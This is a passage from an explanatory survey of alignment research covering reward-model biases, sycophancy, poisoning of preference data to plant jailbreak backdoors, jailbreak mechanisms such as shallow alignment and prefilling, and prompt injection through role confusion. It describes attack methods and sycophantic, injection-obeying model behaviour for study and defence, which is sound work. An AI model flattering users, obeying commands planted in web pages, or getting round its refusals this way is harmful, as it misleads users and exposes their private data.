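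The AlpacaEval column is harder to interpret. The win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, while the maths score rose by less than four points. AlpacaEval's adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, but it doesn't correct for bold text or lists, and its judge is a GPT-4 model. Some of the gain is probably due to formatting. The answers may also have improved in ways a maths test can't measure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

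### Flattery as a reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when the belief is false. It arises by the same mechanism as the bias toward lists, with agreement in place of format. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when tuning makes sycophancy worse. Gentle tuning increases sycophancy if answers that endorse a user's false belief earn higher rewards on average than answers that correct it. Strong tuning can increase sycophancy even when the averages favour correction, because the exponential in the formula gives the highest rewards so much weight.

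For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% earn 0.5 and 5% are charming enough to earn 2, for an average of about 0.58. With β at 1, tuning lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 42%. With β at 0.2, the charming answers become the most common kind, and the rate of agreement rises to 88%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected it to fall.

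In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They also cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI attributed a regression in its deployed model's behaviour to training that had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. The regression was accidental, but it shows that the problem can get past a large developer's checks.

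### How far do judges depart from people?

A preference for lists is a flaw in a reward model only if the people it is meant to imitate don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human and model preferences for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of the feature, then rewrite the result without it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers gave the same pairs to four open reward models and to three commercial models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

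On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the vague answer says that it "supports health" and "enhances well-being", while the better one explains that it reduces visceral fat and inflammation.

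For structure, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time and people preferred it about as often, so much of the models' preference for lists seems to come from people.

In the sycophancy tests, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, which suggests no strong preference either way, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. The commercial judges chose it 75–85% of the time, so flattery would work better on them than on the human raters. These results complicate the idea that models simply pick up sycophancy from raters. However, all the questions were single-turn and in English, and sycophancy may work differently in a long conversation.

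### Can developers remove the bias?

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's bias toward bold text and lists by deleting every training pair in which an answer used either format. This removed 57% of their data, and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better answer. They got better results by training the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format. The training pushes any correlation with the number of bold words or list items into the format score, which the developer can then ignore. This cut the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, and accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%.

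Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original good answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Because the biased answer always loses in the new pairs, the reward model probably learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. The penalty helps if the model previously scored the feature more favourably than people do, but does harm if its scores already matched people's preferences.

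A newer approach edits the reward model while it runs instead of changing its training. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found neurons whose activity rises or falls with a superficial feature, such as an answer's length or its number of exclamation marks. They held those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. In their example, the unedited reward model slightly preferred a long answer that used bold text and attributed autumn leaf colours to an invented "autumn hormone". After the edit, it preferred a short, correct answer.

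The original gap in that example was only 0.016, so a small change could reverse it, and the benchmark improvements were also small. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, the edit raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93% to 78.02%. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.12% but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer. The edit did less damage than the penalty mainly because it had a smaller effect overall.

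The edit looked better when Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label data for DPO. With labels from an edited 2-billion-parameter reward model, a Llama 3 8B model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 41.89%, compared with 37.53% without the edit and 40.63% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But the edit did not make the Llama model's answers shorter. With Gemma 2 9B, the same edited reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate slightly and lowered the unadjusted one.

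### Who can take advantage?

A developer can try to raise a model's place on a leaderboard by tuning it towards the judge's biases. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models on AlpacaEval's prompts, first with a standard reward model and then with one they had corrected for bias towards bold text and lists. Llama 3 70B fell from second place to fifth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. The corrected ranking, which still placed an 8-billion-parameter Llama above a version of GPT-4, was probably still distorted, because the corrected reward model was built on Llama and may favour answers from Llama models.

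We can't tell from leaderboard rankings whether a developer meant to exploit the judge's preferences. Tuning a model against an ordinary reward model may produce the formatting that the judge likes, even if the developer never looked at the leaderboard. A developer trying to exploit the judge could use the same training run, so a deliberate attempt would be hard to prove.

An author whose text is scored by a model can gain an advantage just by putting key phrases in bold, without training anything or seeing inside the judge. In the controlled test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer in 80% of pairs, called 19% ties and preferred the plain version in only 1%. Bold type also doesn't look suspicious to an editor, unlike an instruction hidden in the text for a model reviewer. But the studies tested answers to chat questions, so the advantage may be smaller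 for an essay or a job application, particularly if the judge has to follow a detailed marking scheme.

### Tampering with the tuning data

The biases described so far came from honest raters or from researchers who added them openly. An attacker with access to the data can also poison it by adding or altering examples to teach the model something its developer doesn't want. A backdoor is a habit taught this way that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular word.

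Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed that dishonest annotation can plant a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. They assumed the attacker was an annotator who could write prompts and choose between answers but had no access to the model or the training code. They simulated the attack on Anthropic's public data with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

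Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. The language model was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor survived the full process only when the attacker had mislabelled around 5% of the data. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the answers, so the attacker can no longer mislabel them directly. The attack also assumes that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts at this stage.

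Whether 5% is a lot depends on how many people label the data. If 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, shared the work equally, each would supply 2.5%. One annotator could then corrupt a reward model like this one, but it would take two to affect the language model. Either attack is harder for one person when there are more annotators.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, because even with 10% of the data poisoned, the reward model was as accurate as before on prompts without the trigger. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write a prompt and another rank the answers, which would reduce an attacker's control.

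*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data can plant a jailbreak backdoor even when a program, rather than human raters, supplies the reward. It also describes RLHFPoison, an earlier attack on human feedback. The attacker's goal was longer answers, and the model gave much longer ones when a trigger was present.

Poisoning can also make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection in general, with no secret word. Tuning data often lacks examples in which a stranger's instruction should be ignored, as the previous section noted. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, found that adding examples that reward a model for obeying such instructions makes it much more vulnerable. The attacker only needs to get these examples into the data, for instance by publishing a dataset that a developer downloads,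 working as an annotator, or submitting false feedback as an ordinary user.

The researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. They tested 49 combinations of a user's task and an injected task, such as summarising a text that contains a request to detect spam. An attack counted as a success only if the model did the injected task and not the user's. Attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded 39% of the time after DPO on clean data from one source, and 66% of the time after DPO on the poisoned data. For Gemma 7B the rate rose from 22% to 54%, and for Llama 2 7B only from 27% to 39%. Supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 40% to 60%.

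Shao and colleagues suggest that models which already follow instructions well may be easier to poison in this way, since Llama 3 and Gemma also scored higher on general benchmarks. This is a guess based on four models. Even without poisoning, these models followed the injected instruction in a fifth to two-fifths of cases.

The poisoning left few traces in standard tests. Llama 3 scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after clean tuning and 63.6% after poisoned tuning. The researchers also tried two backdoor detectors. One scans a whole model for signs of tampering, and it gave the clean and poisoned versions almost identical scores, both high enough to raise an alarm. The other checks each incoming prompt. With false alarms held to 5%, it caught at least 98% of the most elaborate injections sent to the DPO model but no more than 16% of the simplest ones. It caught none of the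 simplest injections sent to the supervised model.

Both detectors look for a fixed trigger or a fixed response, and this attack has neither. A developer might do better by searching the training data, because each poisoned example contains a visible conflict between two instructions. Shao and colleagues mention an existing injection detector that could do this, but they did not test it. Their experiments also don't show whether 100 poisoned examples would matter in a set of a million, where they would be 0.01% of the data.

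Rando and Tramèr's attack and Shao and colleagues' attack were both laboratory experiments on data and models that the researchers controlled. Their case that real attackers could do the same is based on how developers collect data, not on a known incident. The lack of a known incident is only weak reassurance, since developers have little reason to look for poisoning in a model that scores normally on benchmarks.

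## Why can a demand about wording or format override a refusal?

A user can sometimes weaken a model's refusals without tampering with its training, by demanding that the answer be worded in a certain way. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced this to a conflict between the things a chat model has learned to do, which they call competing objectives.

### Competing objectives

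A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These don't conflict on most prompts, but a user can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two.

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A user asks for the name and adds that the answer must begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. This second demand is harmless in itself, and raters mark a model down for refusing harmless instructions, so the model obeys. In the text it learned from, people who cheerfully agree to answer a question hardly ever refuse in the next sentence, so once the model has written the phrase, the most likely continuation is the name.

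Style rules can also override a refusal. Tuned models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and a rule about vocabulary or tone can exclude those phrases. The model follows the rule, so it begins a different kind of answer and then continues it.

The RLHF objective shows why tuning doesn't simply settle the conflict in favour of refusal. Suppose the starting model refuses to name the murderer 10% of the time, refusing earns 0.5 more reward than answering, and β is 0.1. As in the earlier bullet-point example, the tuned model then refuses about 94% of the time. Now suppose meeting the demand about the opening adds 0.3 to the reward. The table gives the new optimum, leaving out answers that name the murderer without the demanded opening.

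| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 10% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Demanded opening, then the name | 89.99% | 0.3 | 54% |
| Demanded opening, then a refusal | 0.01% | 0.8 | 1% |

Refusals fall from 94% to about 46%, even though refusing still gets a higher reward than obeying the demand. The answer with the highest reward refuses while also meeting the demand, but the starting model would write it only once in 10,000 tries, and the KL penalty keeps it rare. If the starting model wrote it once in 100 tries, the tuned model would give the name only 29% of the time.

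These numbers are invented, but Wei and colleagues make the same point about the objective used for InstructGPT. It contains a KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, so even safety training has to balance refusing a request against continuing the text plausibly.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Wei and colleagues also describe a different cause, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model may have learned to read Base64, a scheme that writes data as a string of letters and digits, from seeing it on the web. If its safety training only showed it refusing requests written in ordinary sentences, the model may follow an encoded instruction that it would refuse in plain text.

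In principle, a developer can fix this by adding refusal examples of the missing kind, though there are a great many kinds. Competing objectives are harder to fix that way. The detective-novel request is in plain English and could match one in the training data word for word. The model has learned to refuse it, but the demand about the opening outweighs that training.

### The 2023 test

Wei and colleagues tested their account on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had both undergone extensive safety training. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming, which had informed that training. To test the models on new requests, they had GPT-4 generate more and kept the 317 that neither model would answer when asked directly. The researchers read the outputs themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

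On the 32 requests, the best single method succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-4 and 84% against Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three best methods on the 317 new requests. The best single method succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-4 and 89% against Claude. An attacker who could try all three and keep whichever worked would have succeeded on 96% and 99%. These results are historical, since both models are long out of date.

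The control experiments matter more to the explanation than the success rates do. They kept the form of a demand and changed its content. One required the model to begin with a neutral greeting instead of an agreeable phrase. Another used style rules that encouraged the features of a refusal instead of excluding them. The table converts the published rates into numbers of requests.

| What accompanied the request | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
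|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Demand for an agreeable opening | 7 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Demand for a neutral opening | 2 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Style rules that hinder refusal | 8 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| The same rules inverted | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

An extra instruction therefore does little unless it makes refusing awkward. The evidence from the style rules is fairly good, because inverting them removed the effect in both models. The evidence about openings is weaker. It comes from GPT-4 alone, and a difference of five requests in 32 could partly be chance. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

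Claude's results also show the limits of training against one family of attacks. Its training had apparently targeted harmful role play, and every role-play method failed. It even refused a harmless request presented as role play. Yet other methods succeeded on all 32 requests.

### How deep does safety training go?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared tuned models' probabilities with those of their base models, which they could do because the models were open. They found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, a condition they call shallow safety alignment.

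A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a forbidden answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer})=P(\text{opening})\times P(\text{rest}\mid\text{opening}).$$

Training can make a model unlikely to reveal information just by making it less likely to open agreeably, even if it still usually reveals the information after such an opening. Suppose a model asked about the murderer opens agreeably 1% of the time and gives the name in 95% of those cases. It reveals the name in about 1% of its answers, so it looks safe in testing. But if a demand about wording raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 60%, the model gives the name 57% of the time.

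To measure what training had changed, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to each. They fed these answers to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and to the corresponding base models. At each position *k* they computed

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

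where *x* is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. In both pairs of models this divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Some of the decline in divergence may occur because earlier words narrow down what can come next, making any two related models agree more as a text goes on. But when Qi and colleagues later trained Llama 2 to refuse from the middle of an answer, the divergence at later positions rose a lot, so the low values were not inevitable.

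Another of their experiments shows why a few tokens can be enough. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14.1%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training only has to supply the start. The chat models seem to have learned to produce that start, since about 96% of their answers to these requests began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

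Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples that either answer or refuse, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. RLHF rewards only answers that the model itself produces. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training hardly ever penalises what it would do there. For the same reason, training rarely rewards the answer in the last row of the detective-novel table.

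### Fixing the opening in advance

Some programming interfaces let a developer prefill the assistant's answer, which means writing its first words for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, producing formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role play. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also prefill answers, because they control the whole token sequence.

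Prefilling makes the first factor in the product irrelevant, since the model doesn't choose the opening. Without an attack, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content close to 0% of the time. When Qi and colleagues fixed the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose to 42.1%. It was 51.5% with ten tokens and 57% with 40. The rate levels off well short of 100%, so safety training has some influence past the opening, but not nearly enough to stop the attack.

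Output format controls in a programming interface can create a similar weakness, because they can also stop a model from starting its response with a refusal.

### Two remedies for shallow alignment

The more direct remedy is to supply the missing examples. Qi and colleagues built 256 in which a harmful request is followed by part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. During training, the harmful text was left out half the time and was otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. The researchers mixed in harmless requests, paired with Llama 2 7B Chat's original answers, to keep the model useful.

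| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of the answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was largest on the attack that most resembled the new examples. Attacks using optimised text still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning the model on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

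The other remedy deals with fine-tuning. Companies often let customers train a model further on their own data, and a customer with 100 harmful examples can remove its refusals very quickly. In one run, six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the opening tokens, so Qi and colleagues tried holding those tokens in place. Their loss for an example answer is

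$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

This training loss resembles the DPO loss, but it compares the model's probability for each token with the original model's, and each position *t* has its own $\beta_t$. A large $\beta_t$ makes learning at that position fade quickly once training raises the token's probability above its original level. If a token has already become ten times as probable as it was originally, its learning signal falls to about 2% of its ordinary strength with $\beta_t$ at 2, but only to 89% with $\beta_t$ at 0.1. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

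After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. Customers with honest purposes would lose little performance. With the constraint, the score for summarising dialogue fell from 51.7 to 50.1, though accuracy on school maths fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. However, the constraint protects a model only when the provider runs the fine-tuning, because anyone who has the weights can choose the ordinary loss.

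### Training for consistency

Developers can also use consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a disguised or embellished request as it does to the plain one. The training answers are the model's own responses to plain requests. If the model already refuses the plain question about the murderer, developers train it to give the same refusal when the question comes with a demand about how the reply should begin.

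Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways to train a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt. One trains the model to give the same output with or without the cues, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching outputs worked better against jailbreaks. Both take their targets from the current model, so the targets don't go out of date as old refusal datasets do.

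Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the idea to prefilling. They generated 23 fixed openings for each harmful request in a benchmark and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 27B to respond as they would without the opening. They then subtracted the compliance rate without a fixed opening from the rate with one. After training on outputs, the difference was 0.0%, so fixing the opening no longer helped the attacker, though the models may still have complied with some requests.

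The versions that match internal states did not help here because their training losses were trivial. This is probably because a token's internal state does not depend on later tokens. A fixed opening comes after the request, so the request's tokens have the same internal states with or without it, which leaves no difference for training to remove.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and jailbreak versions of them, and tested on 100 others. A fixed set of attacks is a lenient test, since a real attacker can change tactics. For a harder test, they also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model for each defended model, rewarding it for successful jailbreaks.

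Their method lets the model being trained write its own answer *y* to the jailbreak prompt $\tilde x$. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request *x*, scores each token of that answer, and training reduces the difference

$$\delta_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

Tokens that the frozen copy finds improbable become less likely. This method and ordinary training on outputs both cut the success rate of existing jailbreak prompts from 32–38% to 0–4%. The two methods differed more against the trained attacker, which succeeded about 97% of the time against the undefended models and close to 0% against those trained with the new method. The paper is inconsistent about the attacker's average success rate after ordinary output training, giving about 5% in its detailed results and 13% in its abstract.

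A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so the side effects of training matter. Ordinary output training reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit scores on tests of science, maths and instruction following. Han and colleagues report that their method preserved much more of the model's ability. But they compared it only with other forms of consistency training, not with RLHF or DPO.

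The formula also suggests that the new method may leave alignment shallow. When the model's answer opens with agreement, the frozen copy scores the later tokens given that opening. If the copy's own safety training covers only openings, it will assign quite a high probability to a harmful continuation, and most of the correction would then fall on the first few tokens. The jailbreak tests wouldn't have revealed this because they changed the prompt and let the model begin its own answer.

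Consistency training also can't teach a model to refuse a harmful request that it already answers when asked plainly. The model will learn to answer the disguised version too. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani which found that such training can reinforce a model's existing misbehaviour.

### Withdrawing the option

Prefilling is simpler to prevent because the provider can stop offering it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, does not support it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, return an error if a developer tries it. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return an error.

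These entries don't mention security as a reason for removing prefilling, and there may be a different one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 always reason before they answer, which fits badly with an answer that someone else has already begun. The change blocks one way to attack these models but doesn't deepen their alignment. A user can still use the prompt to ask for a particular opening, as Wei and colleagues originally did, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can still prefill its answers.

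### Has scale removed the conflict?

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, and making a model larger doesn't change that. Mismatched generalisation might get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover.

In their own comparison, GPT-4 resisted some attacks better than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo but was newly vulnerable to others. One popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 75% against GPT-4. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand encoded requests, while GPT-4 understood them and sometimes complied. The models may also have differed in safety training, so size may not explain these results.

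More recent evidence doesn't settle the matter. Han and colleagues measured a 97% attack success rate against undefended models, which shows that recent small models still had the general weakness. But this result doesn't show what happens as models grow, and because the attacker could use any wording, its successes may not have come from competing objectives. In the public contest described earlier, attackers also beat leading models, but by hijacking agents.

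Even a sharp fall in jailbreaks among the largest models would be hard to attribute to size, because developers have changed their safety training along with model size, and some have added safeguards around the model. Anthropic, for example, says Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers that check requests, and answers as the model writes them. A proper test would compare agreeable and neutral openings at each of several model sizes, with the same safety training throughout. None of these studies did that, so the claim about scale is still unsettled.

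Wei and colleagues also suggested that a full solution might require abandoning the practice of pretraining a model first and fine-tuning it for safety afterwards. The consistency training results are some evidence against this, because a modest amount of further training on ordinary pretrained models cut jailbreak success to nearly zero without changing the models' size. But the attacking model had only a fixed number of training rounds, and a more persistent attacker might have found attacks it missed.

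## Why do models obey instructions in text they were only asked to read?

In the earlier bridge example, the assistant treated a stranger's line in an article as a request. One explanation is that the model recognises that the line came from the article but obeys anyway, because its training rewarded following instructions and rarely penalised obeying strangers. The other is that the model treats the line as if the user had written it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call this second failure "role confusion" and argue that it is why prompt injection works.

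The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a model already identifies who wrote an instruction, developers need to train it to act on that information. If it doesn't, teaching it to rank users above web pages will not help much, because it will apply the ranking to the wrong text.

A model's answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. A model that couldn't tell the roles apart would behave this way, and so would one that could tell them apart but ignored the difference. The model's internal state before it answers would be better evidence. The second explanation predicts that the state for a successfully injected line resembles the state for a real user's message. A stronger test would be to change the part of the state that shows this resemblance, without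 changing the text, and see whether the model still obeys.

### How role probes work

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of those numbers. Ye and colleagues trained probes to estimate which role label surrounds a token. For a token with hidden state $h_t$, the probability of role $r$ is

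$$P(r\mid h_t)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h_t+b_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{w_{r'}\cdot h_t+b_{r'}}},$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and the probability of the tool role "Toolness". "CoTness" is the probability that the token belongs to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

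Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe because messages with the user label also tend to sound like users, with questions and requests. A probe trained on them might just learn to detect questions. It would then give a question in a web page high Userness, regardless of how the model represented the question's source.

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put each passage inside the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool labels in turn. The five copies had identical wording, so the probes couldn't use style to tell them apart. The researchers also added filler text so the probes couldn't infer a passage's label from its position. They trained the probes only on the words of the passage, not on the label tokens, so the probes had to detect how a label changes the states of the words inside it.

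A simplified formula shows why this matters. Suppose a token's hidden state is the sum of a part due to the text, $a$, and a part due to the label, $b$. The user score is then

$$w_{\text{user}}\cdot a+w_{\text{user}}\cdot b+b_{\text{user}}.$$

The five copies of a passage differ only in the middle term, the effect of the label, so the probe has to learn its weights from that effect. On new text, the first term, the effect of the wording, also affects the score. If a message that sounds like a user's gets a high score even inside the tool label, its wording must move the hidden state in roughly the same direction as a real user label does.

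Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it could identify the labels on new passages of web text and the roles in real, correctly labelled conversations, even though its training data contained no conversations.

### When style and label disagree

The first demonstration used a conversation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. This was 83% after the researchers removed every label. When they instead put the whole conversation inside a user label, the reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% and an average Userness of only 2%.

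A second test was closer to an agent reading a web page. The researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations and measured their Userness inside the correct user label, then inside a tool label.

| Model | Userness in user label | Userness in tool label | Toolness in tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
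| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points under the tool label, whereas it would be near zero if the models tracked the labels well. Text in the style of an assistant kept an Assistantness of 85–98% under the tool label. The pattern also held across the models' layers, so the label didn't regain its influence later in the computation.

These were complete messages from real users. Commands planted in web pages seem to cause less confusion, averaging 51% Userness and 33% Toolness in 100 simulated attacks on agents.

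### Does confusion predict obedience?

A high Userness score matters for security only if models are more likely to obey text that scores high. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it. They attributed the command to a user in some versions, to a tool or an assistant in others, and gave no source in the rest.

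They then ran 1,000 attempts, each pairing a randomly chosen version with one of ten Wikipedia articles, and measured the Userness of the command's own tokens. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose fairly steadily in between. Versions that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A false statement about who was speaking therefore changed the command's hidden states, even though its words and real label stayed the same.

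Userness predicted whether an attack would succeed even after accounting for the claimed source of the command, so the score's link to success wasn't just due to commands attributed to a user making better attacks. Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with both factors and found that, for the same claimed source, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. However, all 1,000 attempts used one model and one command, so it's unclear how steep the relationship would be elsewhere.

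The researchers also devised a diagnostic attack, which they tested on six OpenAI models from 2025. It showed that text imitating a model's private reasoning can make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. To test whether the style was responsible, they had another language model rewrite each imitation in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Imitations with absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as those with plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

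The rewriting also lowered the probe scores. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%, and the rewritten versions averaged 29%. In a separate breakdown for this model, partial rewrites had intermediate effects.

| Version of the text | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original imitation | 79% | 61% |
| Partial rewrite A | 75% | 58% |
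| Partial rewrite B | 65% | 42% |
| Partial rewrite C | 60% | 42% |
| Partial rewrite D | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

When Ye and colleagues pooled 626 original and fully rewritten texts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest CoTness band to 90% in the highest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the originals presumably scored high and most of the rewrites low, so the pooled trend may largely repeat the difference between the two groups. Rewriting also changes many things about a text at once, and any of them could affect the model's answer. The agent experiment is more convincing because the command's wording stayed fixed.

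### Role perception and attack memorisation

Many of these models resist ordinary injections, although they should be easy to hijack if they represent user-sounding text in a tool result as user text. In an earlier test by Ye and colleagues, the user's prompt warned the agent about malicious commands, and ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and only 0–2% on the other models. Yet gpt-oss-120b had almost as much role confusion as gpt-oss-20b in the test with real users' messages.

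Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can resist an injection. With role perception, the model identifies a line as part of a tool result, so it doesn't follow instructions in it. With attack memorisation, the model rejects the line because it resembles attacks from its training.

Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore questions that strangers have added to articles, and every added question in the many training articles begins with "Who". If the model has learned only to ignore questions with that opening, it will ignore "Who designed the bridge?" but may still answer "How long is the bridge?" If it has learned to distinguish the user's instructions from text it was given to read, it will ignore both questions because both are in the article.

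Role perception should generalise to new attacks because it depends on the label, which the application's software sets and an attacker can't change by rewording an instruction. Memorisation depends on the wording, so an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it no longer resembles anything in the training data.

The diagnostic attack fits this account. It was new to the models, and adding it to the same commands raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model in the agent test. Ye and colleagues also point out that some models score almost perfectly on fixed sets of attacks but fail against people who adapt their attacks, and cite other work on defences that learn surface cues. They conclude that current models rely on memorisation.

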